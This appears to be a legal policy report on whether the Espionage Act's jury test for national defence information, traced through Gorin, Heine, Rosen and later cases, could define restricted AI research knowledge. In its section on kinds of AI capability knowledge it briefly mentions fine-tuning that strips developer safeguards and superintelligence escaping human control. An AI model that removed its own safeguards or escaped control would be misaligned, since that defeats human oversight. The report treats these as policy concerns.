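# Can the jury test for national defence information define restricted AI capability knowledge?

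## What the Espionage Act protects, and what AI capability knowledge is

The Espionage Act is a United States criminal statute that punishes people who gather, keep or pass on defence secrets. Congress passed it in June 1917, and its main provisions are now in sections 793 to 798 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. The two that matter most, sections 793 and 794, protect "information relating to the national defense". Congress never defined the phrase, and in each prosecution a jury decides whether the information fits it. Lawyers call information that fits national defence information, or NDI.

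Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) believe that some of the field's knowledge is too dangerous to share, and they want governments to restrict it. Under such restrictions, a scientist about to post a paper would need a legal definition that tells her whether the paper is lawful. Few people have tried to write one so far. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 ways for governments to check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research, from whistleblower rewards to sting operations, but deliberately leaves open which research the ban would cover. Scher builds on a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out categories of restricted research and leaves a standing body to "interpret and clarify" them when researchers ask where the boundary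 lies. The Espionage Act takes another approach, in which the statute uses a general phrase and a jury applies it after the event.

### Sections 793 and 794

Each of the six main offences in section 793 of the U.S. Code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, begins with the word "whoever", so the section applies even to people who have never worked for the government or held a security clearance. Paragraphs (a) to (c) punish a person who enters or spies on a defence site, who copies or takes defence documents, or who receives them with reason to believe that someone obtained them in breach of the Act. All three require that the person be seeking defence information. Paragraphs (a) and (b) also require that the person intend, or have reason to believe, that the information will be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation.

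Paragraphs (d) and (e), which prosecutors use against leakers, punish anyone who wilfully gives defence information to a "person not entitled to receive it" or wilfully keeps it. The recipient need not be a foreigner or a spy. A lawful holder, such as an official with a clearance, commits the keeping offence by refusing to hand the material over on demand. Someone who had no right to it must hand it over even without a demand. Paragraph (f) also punishes a person entrusted with defence information who loses it through gross negligence, or who knows of its loss or theft and fails to report it promptly. Each of these offences carries a maximum of ten years in prison.

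*Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023), a survey for the Congressional Research Service, found that no defendant was acquitted on the ground that the public interest justified the leak. It also found that the government had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing leaked material, although the section's text contains no exception for the press.

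Two details of the drafting bear on AI. First, in 1950 Congress added to the list of protected sites research laboratories and places where instruments "for use in time of war" are under research or development by agreement with the government. A private AI company that develops military systems under a federal contract could arguably fall within that list; a company selling a chatbot to the public probably would not. Second, paragraphs (d) and (e) distinguish physical items from "information". The items include code books, blueprints, instruments and a "model", by which Congress cannot have meant a trained neural network. As Mulligan and Elsea explain, the prosecution must show that the holder had reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation, but only when the case involves bare information rather than a document or other object. A training method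 that one engineer explains to another over the telephone is plainly information. A hard drive that holds a trained model looks more like an object, but the file can be transferred without the drive, so a court could treat the model as either.

Section 794, which covers classic spying, punishes anyone who passes NDI to a foreign government, party or armed force, or to one of their agents or citizens, intending or having reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment, or death in a few situations, such as when the offence directly concerned nuclear weapons, war plans or a "major weapons system". In wartime, the section also punishes anyone who collects or publishes certain military information intending it to reach the enemy.

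Both sections depend on a link to the national defence, a term the Supreme Court read broadly in *Gorin v. United States* (1941) to include the armed forces and the "related activities of national preparedness". Much AI work would easily fit that description.

### What a classification stamp adds

Neither section contains the word "classified". Classified information is information that an official has marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret under an executive order. Wellerstein (2022), in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*, dates the first such order to 1940, when the Espionage Act had been in force for 23 years. Franklin Roosevelt's order let officials mark military papers as secret, confidential or restricted.

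A classification marking is neither necessary nor sufficient for information to be protected under sections 793 and 794. Kedian (2022), in *The Classification Status of Trump’s Mar-a-Lago Documents*, writes that courts have required the information to be closely held, meaning that the government has kept it from the public, and its disclosure to be potentially damaging to the United States or useful to an enemy. Unclassified information can meet both conditions, though Kedian thinks this is rare, and classified information can fail them, because the jury must decide whether each is met and is not bound by an official's marking.

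The jury formally decides both conditions for itself, but prosecutors usually prove them by showing that the information was classified, even where classification is not the legal criterion. Mulligan and Elsea observe that courts also seem to defer to the executive's view of what counts as defence information. Private companies produce most of the relevant AI knowledge, and no official has marked it as classified. A prosecutor who wanted to bring that knowledge within section 793 would therefore have to prove secrecy and potential harm without an official judgement for jurors to rely on.

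Four other provisions work differently, and because of them the rule holds for most espionage law and not for all of it.

Section 798, which Congress added to the Espionage Act in 1951, applies to anyone who knowingly and wilfully discloses classified information about codes, cipher equipment or communications intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines classified information here as information that a government agency has "specifically designated" for limited distribution on national security grounds. The jury must find that the designation existed at the time of the offence, but the definition does not let jurors consider whether it was wise. The section is less clear about how much harm the prosecution must show. Mulligan and Elsea take it to require, for every offence, some prejudice to the United States or some benefit to a foreign government at its expense.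 But the sentence is so clumsy that this requirement could also be read as applying only to a person who "uses" the information, in which case disclosure alone would be a crime.

Section 1924 of title 18 applies when an official, contractor or consultant of the federal government knowingly removes classified material without authority, intending to keep it at an unauthorised location. In 2018, Congress raised the maximum sentence from one year to five, according to the U.S. Code's *Unauthorized removal and retention of classified documents or material* (2023).

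Section 783 of title 50 of the U.S. Code applies when a federal employee discloses information to someone, with reason to know that the information is classified and reason to believe that the recipient is a foreign agent. It also covers employees of companies in which the government holds most of the stock, and it punishes foreign agents who knowingly receive the information.

The Atomic Energy Act protects Restricted Data, the information about nuclear weapons and materials that Congress made secret by subject matter. Its main offence, the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, covers anyone who holds such data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and discloses it intending to injure the United States or secure an advantage for a foreign nation, or with reason to believe it will be used to do so. A companion offence, *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, requires no such intent. It covers current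 and former government staff, contractors and licensees who knowingly give the data to an unauthorised person.

Sections 798, 1924 and 783 thus depend on an earlier decision by an official, and the Atomic Energy Act depends on a subject that Congress chose in advance. In 2000 Congress passed a broader bill that would have imposed up to three years in prison on any present or former holder of authorised access who wilfully disclosed any classified information to an unauthorised person. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of National Security Information* (2006) describes the aim as sparing prosecutors the need to prove damage to national security. President Clinton vetoed the bill. Congress returned to the idea two years later but settled for a review, and the Justice Department reported that the existing statutes were enough. A classification marking alone therefore creates criminal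 liability only for particular subjects, people or recipients.

### Two meanings of "national defense information"

Writers on secrecy use the term "national defence information" (NDI) in two incompatible ways, and the difference affects any attempt to apply the idea to AI. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, uses it for everything that officials classify under executive orders, and contrasts it with Restricted Data, which has its own statute. The label works well enough for that contrast. Mark and Scher (2025) adopt Wellerstein's usage in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to restricting AI. They write that the rise of research secrecy led to the creation of an NDI category that "encompassed all classified information".

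Courts use the term NDI differently, to mean whatever information the jury in a section 793 prosecution finds to satisfy the statutory phrase as judges have narrowed it. The phrase dates from 1917, well before physicists began to withhold their results on nuclear fission. *Lawfare* published Kedian's account of the courts' meaning on the same day as Wellerstein's article, which uses the other sense.

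In Wellerstein's usage, officials create the category by marking documents, and a version for AI would be a classification scheme run by an agency. Nobody creates the category in advance in the courts' usage, so a jury could convict over a paper that no official had ever seen and acquit over one marked Top Secret. This report uses the courts' meaning from here on because it is the right one for the Espionage Act. Writing about AI has explored this meaning less. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists legal precedents for protecting AI secrets that include the handling of classified information, secrecy orders on inventions, nuclear secrecy, export controls and censorship before publication, but not a jury's judgement under a general phrase.

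### The kinds of AI capability knowledge

AI capability knowledge is a working term, not a legal one, for knowledge that lets someone build, improve or draw out a powerful AI ability, or that an AI with such an ability has produced. Restricted AI capability knowledge is the part that a law would forbid people to share freely. Whether anyone can define that part depends on the kind of knowledge, and five kinds need separate treatment.

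Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without understanding how its makers built it. Nobody arrives at the same numbers by independent thought, so a copy in the wrong hands was probably stolen, leaked or deliberately released. In this respect weights resemble a code book more than a scientific finding, and they fit the list of objects in section 793 better than any other AI capability knowledge does.

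Training algorithms are the procedures by which developers produce those numbers, including recipes for choosing and preparing data. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls the valuable ones "algorithmic secrets". They let people train powerful models with fewer resources or give models new abilities, and the paper notes that they increasingly go unpublished for commercial reasons. An algorithm may fit on a page, and outsiders can discover it independently. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came from work that needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, the Nvidia chips common in AI data centres. Few private individuals own that much hardware, but a modest laboratory can. Scher also cautions that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in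 large ones. The scarce knowledge may therefore be that a given idea works at full scale. Mostly the owners of large computing clusters can learn this, and one of their employees could pass it on in a sentence.

A finished model often has abilities that it does not display in ordinary use. Methods of drawing them out include ways of phrasing requests, software that lets a model use tools or work in many steps, and brief further training, some of which removes a developer's safeguards. How dangerous a method is depends on the model it is used on. A method that does nothing of interest with this year's public models may be hazardous with next year's, which creates a difficulty for any law that judges information at the moment of disclosure.

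Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model can help with tasks such as making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Governments and customers can learn of a model's dangers from a published score, but a thief can use the same score to decide which model is worth stealing. A full test report may also include the questions, the model's answers and the method that produced them, so one document can hold several kinds of AI capability knowledge.

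The last kind, discoveries made by AI, need not be about AI. A model might find a flaw in widely used software, a weakness in a cipher or a route to a toxic compound. Existing law covers some of these discoveries because of their subject. On the government's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, a nuclear weapon design would be Restricted Data whoever or whatever produced it. Section 798 would cover a weakness in a government cipher, but only once an agency had designated the information, and it is unclear whether an agency may designate what a private laboratory found by itself. For most other discoveries, AI's involvement does not change how the existing secrecy statutes apply.

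People want to restrict AI capability knowledge for different reasons, and what they would restrict depends on the reason. Scher is concerned about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, which might escape control and cause human extinction. Progress in AI depends on computing power, data and algorithms, so a halt that controlled only chips would still let data and algorithms improve. On this view, training algorithms are the main target, even when the people using them are careful and well-meaning. Mark and Scher add the fear of misuse by rogue actors, which is more a reason to restrict weights, methods of drawing out abilities and hazardous discoveries. They also mention wanting to keep a national lead over rivals. That motive is the closest to the Espionage Act's concern with the "advantage of any foreign nation", and it would cover almost anything a competitor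 lacks, whether or not it is dangerous in itself.

Mark and Scher use the best historical argument for withholding research, which comes from physics. Early in the Second World War, scientists outside Germany held back a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. Their secrecy may have delayed the German programme by years, because German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained enough of.

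Some of the same community argued the other side. Wellerstein recounts how veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, campaigned in 1945 and 1946 against a broad secrecy law. They argued that there was "no secret" to keep, because anyone with a well-equipped laboratory could rediscover the science, and that secrecy would stifle research in whichever country imposed it. Applied to AI, their first point is a strong argument against restricting training algorithms but a very weak one against protecting weights, which no laboratory can rediscover. Their second point has force wherever the law is unclear. Scher expects criminal penalties to cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Supporters of a halt intend the law to have that effect, but scientists working near the forbidden area who cannot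 tell from the statute whether their work is legal would have the same reason to stop.

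## How a jury decides whether information relates to the national defence

In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that jurors rather than judges decide whether information relates to the national defence under the Espionage Act. A Soviet agent had bought the contents of American naval intelligence reports about Japan, most of which looked trivial. An AI prosecution would raise the same difficulty, because lay readers usually cannot see why a training recipe or a table of test scores matters.

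### The reports from San Pedro

Hafis Salich, a naturalised citizen born in Moscow and a former Berkeley police officer, was a civilian investigator for the Naval Intelligence office at San Pedro, California. Mihail Gorin, a Soviet citizen, organised tourist trips to the Soviet Union from an office in Los Angeles and also gathered information for his government. In March 1938 Salich, who was short of money, agreed to tell Gorin what the office's reports contained about Japanese activities. He took $1,700, which he later described as a loan, and told federal agents he had thought the United States and the Soviet Union had a common cause. The arrangement came to light when a dry cleaner's salesman found a $50 bill and one of Salich's typed summaries in the pocket of Gorin's suit.

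The Supreme Court put the number of reports at over fifty, while Haney (1940), in the earlier appeals court ruling in *Gorin v. United States*, put it at about 43. The reports recorded the movements of Japanese officials and private citizens on the west coast, the movements of fishing boats that the navy suspected of spying, and the photographing of American warships. The page in the suit pocket described a San Diego man whose acquaintances beat him up after he said he was not a fascist. Haney conceded that none of the reports described the army, the navy or their equipment, and that most of them "appear innocuous" on their face.

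The jury convicted both men on all three counts and acquitted Gorin's wife. Gorin's longest sentence was six years and Salich's was four, and each man also received a $10,000 fine.

On appeal their lawyers argued that the Act protected only information about the places and things it lists, such as ships, forts and code books. They said a wider reading would let the government prosecute people for passing on published reports about food production, civil aviation or stocks of raw materials, which all matter greatly in a war. A jury would then have to decide whether an innocuous report on a crop yield was "connected" with the national defence. They also pointed out that in 1917 the House of Representatives had proposed a sweeping definition of national defence, which the final bill left out.

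Justice Stanley Reed, who wrote for the Court, saw no significance in the deletion and held that the list did not limit the Act. The phrase's scope depended on a connection with the armed forces and preparation for war. He answered the objection about the crop report by pointing to the requirement of intent. When the government has published a report and there is no reason for secrecy, a person who passes it on is unlikely to intend to give a foreign power an advantage. The same requirement helped persuade him that the phrase was not unconstitutionally vague.

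Reed readily found that the reports themselves related to the national defence. They came from the navy's own counter-espionage files and showed what the navy knew, so a foreign government could use them to check how good the Americans were at catching spies, or to warn people whom the navy was watching. An AI laboratory's record of failed experiments is a close parallel. A juror would see a list of things that did not work, and might not realise that a competitor could use it to skip expensive training runs.

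### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

At the trial, defence lawyers asked the judge to rule, as a matter of law, that none of the reports dealt with the national defence. The judge left the question to the jury, and the Supreme Court approved. The judge tells the jury what kind of information the statute covers, and the jury decides whether the information in the case is of that kind.

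Reed compared this with the way juries decide negligence when nobody disputes the facts. If everyone agrees that a driver was doing forty miles an hour in fog, the jury still has to decide whether a reasonable person would have driven at that speed, and no further fact will settle it. Similarly, everyone in Gorin's trial could read the reports, but the jury had to judge whether they were closely enough connected with defence.

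The judge told the jurors that the connection between the information and the national defence must be "reasonable and direct", and neither strained nor arbitrary. The information had to bear on how well a ship, a base or a store of supplies would help defend the country, and it could also concern what another nation knew about American weaknesses. If a place or thing had different uses in peacetime and wartime, the jurors were to distinguish information about one use from information about the other. Reed thought that a judge could go no further, and that "further elaboration would not clarify".

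The instruction about peacetime and wartime uses works for a dockyard, but it would give jurors very little help with AI. A method that makes a model better at finding faults in software helps the software's owner to repair it and an attacker to break into it, and explaining the method for one purpose also explains it for the other. Jurors could not separate the two uses, so they could treat almost every advance in general-purpose AI as defence information, or almost none, and still be following the judge's instruction.

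The comparison with negligence is weaker than Reed suggested. Jurors judge a driver by their own experience of driving, but few have experience of naval intelligence or of training a neural network. Drivers also learn what counts as negligent from many verdicts, settlements and insurance claims. Espionage trials are too rare to have provided similar guidance.

The jury decides only questions on which reasonable people may differ, so a judge who thinks that no reasonable jury could connect the information with national defence must acquit. Gorin's lawyers asked for an acquittal on this ground and failed. A judge cannot order a conviction, however obvious the connection.

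### From the indictment to the verdict

In a modern prosecution under section 793, the indictment identifies particular documents or conversations. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that each item it relies on was NDI, meaning that it was both closely held and potentially damaging.

Jurors can rarely tell from a document alone whether it relates to the national defence, so they also rely on witnesses. The trial of Nelson Drummond, a navy clerk who sold classified papers to Soviet agents from 1957 to 1962, turned mainly on six documents that federal agents said they had found in his car. According to the Second Circuit (1965), the federal appeals court in New York, the trial judge told the jurors to examine the documents and consider the testimony of witnesses who had explained their content, significance and possible uses. In practice, the prosecution calls officials who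 worked with the secret and can explain why an adversary would want it. The defence cross-examines them and may call its own experts to show that the same facts had appeared in newspapers.

The prosecution will also point to the classification marking. Four of Drummond's documents carried a printed legend stating that they contained information affecting the national defence within the meaning of sections 793 and 794, which was the question the jury had to decide. Drummond's lawyers argued on appeal that the judge should have covered the legend. The Second Circuit held that the jury could see it because it was relevant to whether Drummond had reason to believe that the papers would hurt the United States or help another country. The trial judge had also warned the jurors that whether a document related to the national defence was a question of fact for them, and "not a question of how they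 were marked".

Defendants have since made the same argument. Jeffrey Sterling, a former officer of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), was charged with leaking defence secrets to a *New York Times* reporter. His lawyers argued in 2011 that classification was "not conclusive" and could not by itself meet the prosecution's burden of proof. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, agreed, saying that classified diplomatic or law enforcement information would generally not count as national defence information. It also noted that the indictment mislabelled the charges as disclosure and retention of "classified information". A jury nevertheless convicted Sterling in 2015.

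A classification marking is evidence because it records that a trained official once judged disclosure harmful, and it warned the holder of this. Most AI capability knowledge has no equivalent. A company's "confidential" label shows only that the company wanted to keep something from competitors. An internal assessment that a model could help someone attack a power grid would be better evidence of the danger and of what employees knew about it. But the company writes such assessments for its own purposes and may rate a model as more or less dangerous than an outsider would.

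After the evidence, the judge instructs the jury, which returns a verdict of guilty or not guilty on each count without giving reasons. Drummond's first jury could not agree on either count. His second convicted him of conspiring to deliver defence documents, for which the judge sentenced him to life imprisonment, but could not agree on whether he had attempted to deliver them. Nobody outside the jury room can tell whether the second jury's disagreement had anything to do with what the documents contained.

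### Showing secrets to twelve strangers

To convict someone of disclosing a secret, the government usually has to reveal it to a jury in a public courtroom. Congress tried to make this easier in 1980 with the Classified Information Procedures Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants*, the act was mainly meant to deal with the conflict between a defendant's rights and the government's need for secrecy. One form of that conflict is "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal barely relevant secrets so that the government will drop the case. In other cases, the defendant needs the secret material to get a fair trial.

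The procedure is easiest to follow in the prosecution of Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, two lobbyists for a pro-Israel organisation. The government accused them of obtaining defence information from officials and passing it to colleagues, journalists and foreign diplomats. Judge T. S. Ellis set out the steps in April 2007 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *United States v. Rosen*:

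1. The judge issues an order that controls who may see the secret material. Rosen's and Weissman's lawyers obtained security clearances to read it, but the two defendants did not have clearances.
2. The defence gives notice of any classified information that it expects to bring out at the trial.
3. The judge holds a hearing, closed if the government asks, to decide which of that material is relevant and admissible.
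4. The government may declassify what the judge has admitted, or offer a summary or an admission of the relevant facts in its place. The judge must accept the substitute if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
5. If the judge rejects the substitute, the government can still refuse to disclose the original. The judge may then bar a witness from testifying, decide the point against the government or dismiss the charges.

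At no stage may the judge overrule the classification or declare the information harmless. The judge considers only whether the substitute is fair.

Substitutes work badly when the dispute is about the secret itself, so prosecutors have also tried the "silent witness rule". The witness, lawyers, judge and jurors each have a copy of the document. The witness answers by citing a page and line, the jurors read the passage silently, and the public hears only the reference.

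*United States v. Zettl* (Widener, 1987) describes one early attempt. The government prosecuted a consultant and two managers at GTE, a defence contractor, over classified navy budget documents. The most important was a book of 1,220 pages, about 300 of them classified. The trial judge was willing to use the silent witness rule for everything except the book, which he ordered into open court. The navy told the Attorney General that it would rather abandon the prosecution than see the whole book made public. The appeals court sent the case back so that the government could claim a formal privilege for its secrets.

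In Rosen's case prosecutors proposed to use the rule for virtually all the classified evidence. Witnesses would speak of "Country A" and "Foreign Person Y", and the code would change from one alleged disclosure to another. Jurors would listen to recordings on headphones while the public heard static in place of the secret passages. The plan would have partly closed the testimony on seven of the nine alleged disclosures. Ellis rejected the plan. The defence wanted to show that the supposed secrets were much the same as published news reports, and no lawyer could explain small differences between two texts without saying what was in them. Lawyers also could not usefully question an expert about the damage from a disclosure while calling the disclosed information "the fact on page 10".

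Ellis also worried about how the arrangements would affect the jurors. The executive branch investigates court staff who handle secret papers, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Keeping Government Secrets* discusses, but jurors have no clearances. The government therefore wanted Ellis to order them never to repeat what they had learned. He thought that such an order would in effect tell them that the information was NDI, one of the questions they had to decide. He doubted that most jurors could reconcile the order with an instruction to judge the matter for themselves.

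After eleven days of closed hearings, recorded in his November opinion in *United States v. Rosen* (Ellis, 2007), he still allowed the rule on a small scale. Prosecutors had at first asked to present 36 documents and over 18 minutes of recordings in this way. He permitted 4 minutes and 6 seconds of recordings and apparently no documents, by the count of the Federation of American Scientists (2007). Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2009, before any jury heard it. The judge in Sterling's case later let prosecutors show exhibits to the jury but not to the public, as Courthouse News reported in *Jurors in CIA Leak Trial to See Secret Evidence*.

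The 1980 Act covers only classified information, which would be the first obstacle in an AI prosecution. If no official had classified a company's training method, the Act's procedures would not apply, and the prosecution would have to rely on the ordinary orders judges use to protect trade secrets. If the procedures did apply, model weights would cause little difficulty, because the prosecution could prove that two files were identical, and demonstrate what the model does, without showing anyone the numbers. A training algorithm that fits in a sentence would be much harder to protect, because any summary full enough to be fair to the defendant would probably reveal it. The defence would also want to compare the algorithm in detail with published papers, and Ellis thought codes would make that kind of questioning impossible. The government would then face the same choice as the navy in 1987,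 and would have the strongest reasons to drop the case when the knowledge was most dangerous.

A researcher charged over her own discovery would know the method better than anyone else in court, but the evidence of why it was dangerous might be in documents that her lawyers could read but she could not.

### What a verdict leaves behind

Suppose such a trial reached a verdict, and the jury convicted an engineer for describing a training method at a conference. The verdict would bind the engineer and the government, but other engineers could not learn from it whether the problem was the method, the level of detail or the audience. Another jury could acquit someone who gave the same talk a month later, and neither verdict would set a precedent.

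Appeal courts provide some of the missing guidance. Gorin's appeal established that counter-espionage reports can relate to the national defence even when they describe no weapon or ship. But this guidance is lopsided because the prosecution cannot appeal against an acquittal. Appeal judges therefore never have occasion to explain why a jury was right to find that information fell outside the Act, and they can show where the Act stops applying only when they overturn a conviction. They also usually ask only whether the judge instructed the jury correctly and whether a reasonable jury could have reached its verdict, so in many cases either verdict would stand.

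Obscenity law shows that courts can divide the work between judge and jury differently. There too, a jury decides whether something fits a category that the law describes in general terms. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Miller v. California* (1973), jurors apply the standards of their own community to decide, among other things, whether a work shows sexual conduct in a "patently offensive" way. A jury in Albany, Georgia, convicted a cinema manager named Billy Jenkins for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream Hollywood film, and the state's highest court upheld the verdict. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the justices watched the film and reversed the conviction. They held that juries do not have "unbridled discretion" over what is patently offensive, and they gave examples of the explicit material the test was meant to cover. Cinema managers elsewhere learned from the written opinion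 that a film of that kind was lawful.

Gorin was a foreign agent who had bought the contents of secret reports, and the Court had no comparable reason to treat the exchange as protected speech. A scientist who publishes a paper has a much better claim to the protection that Jenkins received. If Congress made it a crime to publish certain AI research, there would be a strong argument for requiring appeal judges to examine the paper themselves and explain their conclusion. A definition could then develop case by case, but slowly. Judges can assess a film by watching it, but they would need experts to explain what a training method does. They might also have to seal the most informative parts of their opinions.

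### How seldom a jury decides

Most defendants never have a jury decide the question. According to the Pew Research Center, about 90 per cent of federal criminal defendants pleaded guilty in fiscal year 2018, and 2 per cent went to trial. Reality Winner, Daniel Hale and Jack Teixeira, who all disclosed classified documents, also pleaded guilty. Juries convicted Samuel Morison in 1985, Sterling in 2015 and Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who gave the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks, in 2022. An earlier jury had failed to agree on the main charges against Schulte.

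The latest prominent case also ended in a plea. In 2025 prosecutors charged John Bolton, a former national security adviser to President Trump, with 18 counts of retaining or disseminating classified information. He had sent notes of his work to his wife and daughter from personal email accounts, and a hacker with links to Iran later broke into one of the accounts. In June 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawful retention, which carried a maximum of ten years in prison, and agreed to pay $2.25 million. The judge sentenced him to six months in prison on 4 December 2026. Associated Press' *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for five years and the defence for probation.

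Bolton's notes were his own, and intelligence officials later assessed that some of their contents were as sensitive as Top Secret material. At a trial, a jury might have had to decide, item by item, when an official's recollections become defence information. Instead, a judge considered the notes' sensitivity at sentencing. According to ABC News' *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months over classified docs* (2026), the judge relied on information that prosecutors had given him in a classified setting. The case shows that former officials can go to prison for keeping diaries, but it leaves unclear which entries would lead to a prison sentence.

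An AI engineer facing several counts of up to ten years each would have the same reasons to plead guilty, and probably less money for lawyers than Bolton had. Uncertainty about the legal test makes going to trial riskier, so there are fewer verdicts and appeals that might clarify it.

### Jurors and technical evidence

Research on juries gives limited support to the common objection that jurors would not understand the evidence in an AI case. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided the case. Judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of the trials, and they disagreed no more often when the evidence was difficult. This suggests confusion was not driving the verdicts, but it does not show that the verdicts were correct, since judges can misunderstand experts too.

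Valerie Hans and colleagues tested jurors' understanding in *Science in the Jury Box* (2011). They showed 480 people from a jury pool a videotaped mock trial with expert testimony about mitochondrial DNA, a kind of genetic evidence that can link a hair to a family line. The mock jurors understood the testimony moderately well, though some got definitions wrong or drew mistaken inferences. Those with more education, and more courses in science and mathematics, did better. Judge Ellis's prediction that coded testimony would bewilder a jury in Rosen's case was an opinion, and this study doesn't test it, because ordinary expert testimony about DNA has nothing like the handicaps he described.

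These findings apply to only part of an AI trial. Geneticists agree on what a DNA match means, so the jurors only had to understand what the experts already knew. With a good teacher, jurors could probably understand a training method equally well. But they would then have to judge whether disclosing it could have helped somebody do serious harm, and AI experts disagree about that. Even careful jurors who understood all the testimony might have no better reason to believe one expert over another than that one seemed more confident.

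The defence would find expert witnesses more easily than in an ordinary espionage case over, say, a naval code, which is understood mainly by people who work or used to work for the government. Many people who understand machine learning work at universities or rival companies and could testify without a clearance, but some of them would have a commercial interest in the result.

Delay would make the jury's task harder. The Rosen case began in 2005, and its lawyers were still arguing about evidence late in 2007. After such a wait, an AI method might be in textbooks, or in every free model. The jurors would have to ignore that, along with any disaster the method had since figured in, and judge the danger as it stood on the day of the disclosure.

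The best argument for a jury is the jurors' independence rather than their expertise. They have no career at stake, whereas an official may be blamed for a disaster after classifying too little but will rarely hear a complaint about classifying too much. In Rosen's case Ellis remarked that much of the classified material was not self-evidently damaging, and that the government wanted to treat even some published news reports as if they were classified. Having to prove its case to a jury puts pressure on the government not to overstate what needs protection, and may also deter weak prosecutions.

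AI adds a second source of over-secrecy. A company that wants to keep competitors away from a profitable method has a motive to call it dangerous, and an agency that depends on the company for technical advice may well believe the claim. A jury could hear from the competitors, but only if the government prosecuted someone and the defendant refused to plead guilty. If a researcher quietly withdrew her paper, the question would never reach a jury.

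## The requirement that information be closely held, and knowledge held by private companies

Jurors in a section 793 trial can convict only if the information was closely held. That phrase is not in the Espionage Act. Judges added the requirement over several decades, building on a 1945 decision about a man who compiled reports for Germany from magazines and trade catalogues. Courts usually ask whether the United States government kept the information secret. This test is awkward to apply to AI because private companies hold most of the advanced knowledge, and the government may never have seen it.

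### Heine's reports on the aviation industry

Heine, a naturalised American born in Germany, had managed car plants for Ford in Berlin and Cologne. In 1940 Volkswagen asked him to find out what he could about the American car and aircraft industries. He read books, journals and technical handbooks, wrote to aircraft manufacturers, talked to one or two factory employees and questioned attendants at the New York World's Fair. He condensed this into reports on where the factories were, how many people they employed and which planes they were making. He posted the reports to addresses in New York and Lima for forwarding to Germany. A jury convicted him of conspiring to send defence information abroad and of conspiring to act as an unregistered foreign agent.

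On appeal in *United States v. Heine*, Judge Learned Hand (1945) upheld the foreign agent conviction and reversed the other. He began with the breadth of the statute, which forbade sending defence information to the advantage of any foreign nation, including an ally. Steel output, crop yields and medical schools all matter in a modern war. If "relating to the national defense" covered information about all such things, an American could commit a crime by sending a railway map to a Frenchman or a book on modern physics to a Briton.

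Hand considered limiting the phrase to things made only for defence, such as warships, and to ordinary supplies already collected for the forces. Some of Heine's reports would still have fallen within it, because they described military planes, so Hand decided the case on secrecy. The Supreme Court had indicated in Gorin's case that people could pass on what the armed services had published. Hand reasoned that if the services had never tried to withhold information, they had consented to its spread just as clearly as if they had published it. No official had asked the manufacturers to keep quiet, even about planes they were building for the forces.

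Heine had misled his correspondents about why he wanted the information, but Hand held that this did not make it criminal to pass on. He held that sifting and condensing the information did not make it criminal either, because the Act was aimed at the substance of the information and not at making it more convenient to use. An AI system that turns published papers on a dangerous subject into a clear summary does what Heine did, only faster, and on Hand's reasoning the summary would be lawful. Heine had only condensed what he found, so Hand's reasoning is less secure when an AI system's output contains something that none of its sources did, such as a working procedure assembled from steps in ten papers that nobody had connected.

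Hand also did not say that the Act protected only "secrets", a word he thought might be treacherous to define. The manufacturers in his case had been willing to talk, so he did not have to decide what happens when a company guards its own information and the government has expressed no view, which is the usual position of an AI company.

### Leaks, rumours and official estimates

Later judges turned Hand's reasoning into an instruction for jurors. In *United States v. Dedeyan* (1978), Dedeyan, a mathematician at a university laboratory that did defence work, had failed to report that his cousin, who was working for the Soviet Union, had photographed a classified study of how the United States would reinforce its NATO allies. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, rejected his argument that the statutory phrase was too broad, relying on the limits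 the trial judge had explained to the jury. Ten years later Russell wrote the same court's opinion in the appeal of Samuel Morison, who had given satellite photographs to a magazine. The trial judge had told Morison's jury that the photographs must be "closely held", meaning that they had not been made public and were not available to the general public. Kedian notes that judges now often use the phrase in section 793 cases.

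Defendants can usually show that some of the information was already public, so courts have had to decide how much public information is enough for an acquittal. Theresa Squillacote, a Pentagon lawyer, gave defence documents to an undercover FBI agent posing as a South African intelligence officer. She argued that much of their content was already available elsewhere. In *United States v. Squillacote* (2000), the Fourth Circuit held that this did not necessarily remove the documents' protection, which depended on how the government had treated the information. Outsiders may correctly guess the strength of a foreign army, but an official estimate is still valuable to a foreign government because it shows which guess the American government believes.

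Hassan Abu-Jihaad, a signalman on an American destroyer, sent details of his battle group's planned movements to the operators of a jihadist website in London. In *United States v. Abu-Jihaad* (2010), the Second Circuit upheld his conviction because, although some facts about the voyage were public, jurors could reasonably find that others were still secret, including when the ships planned to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

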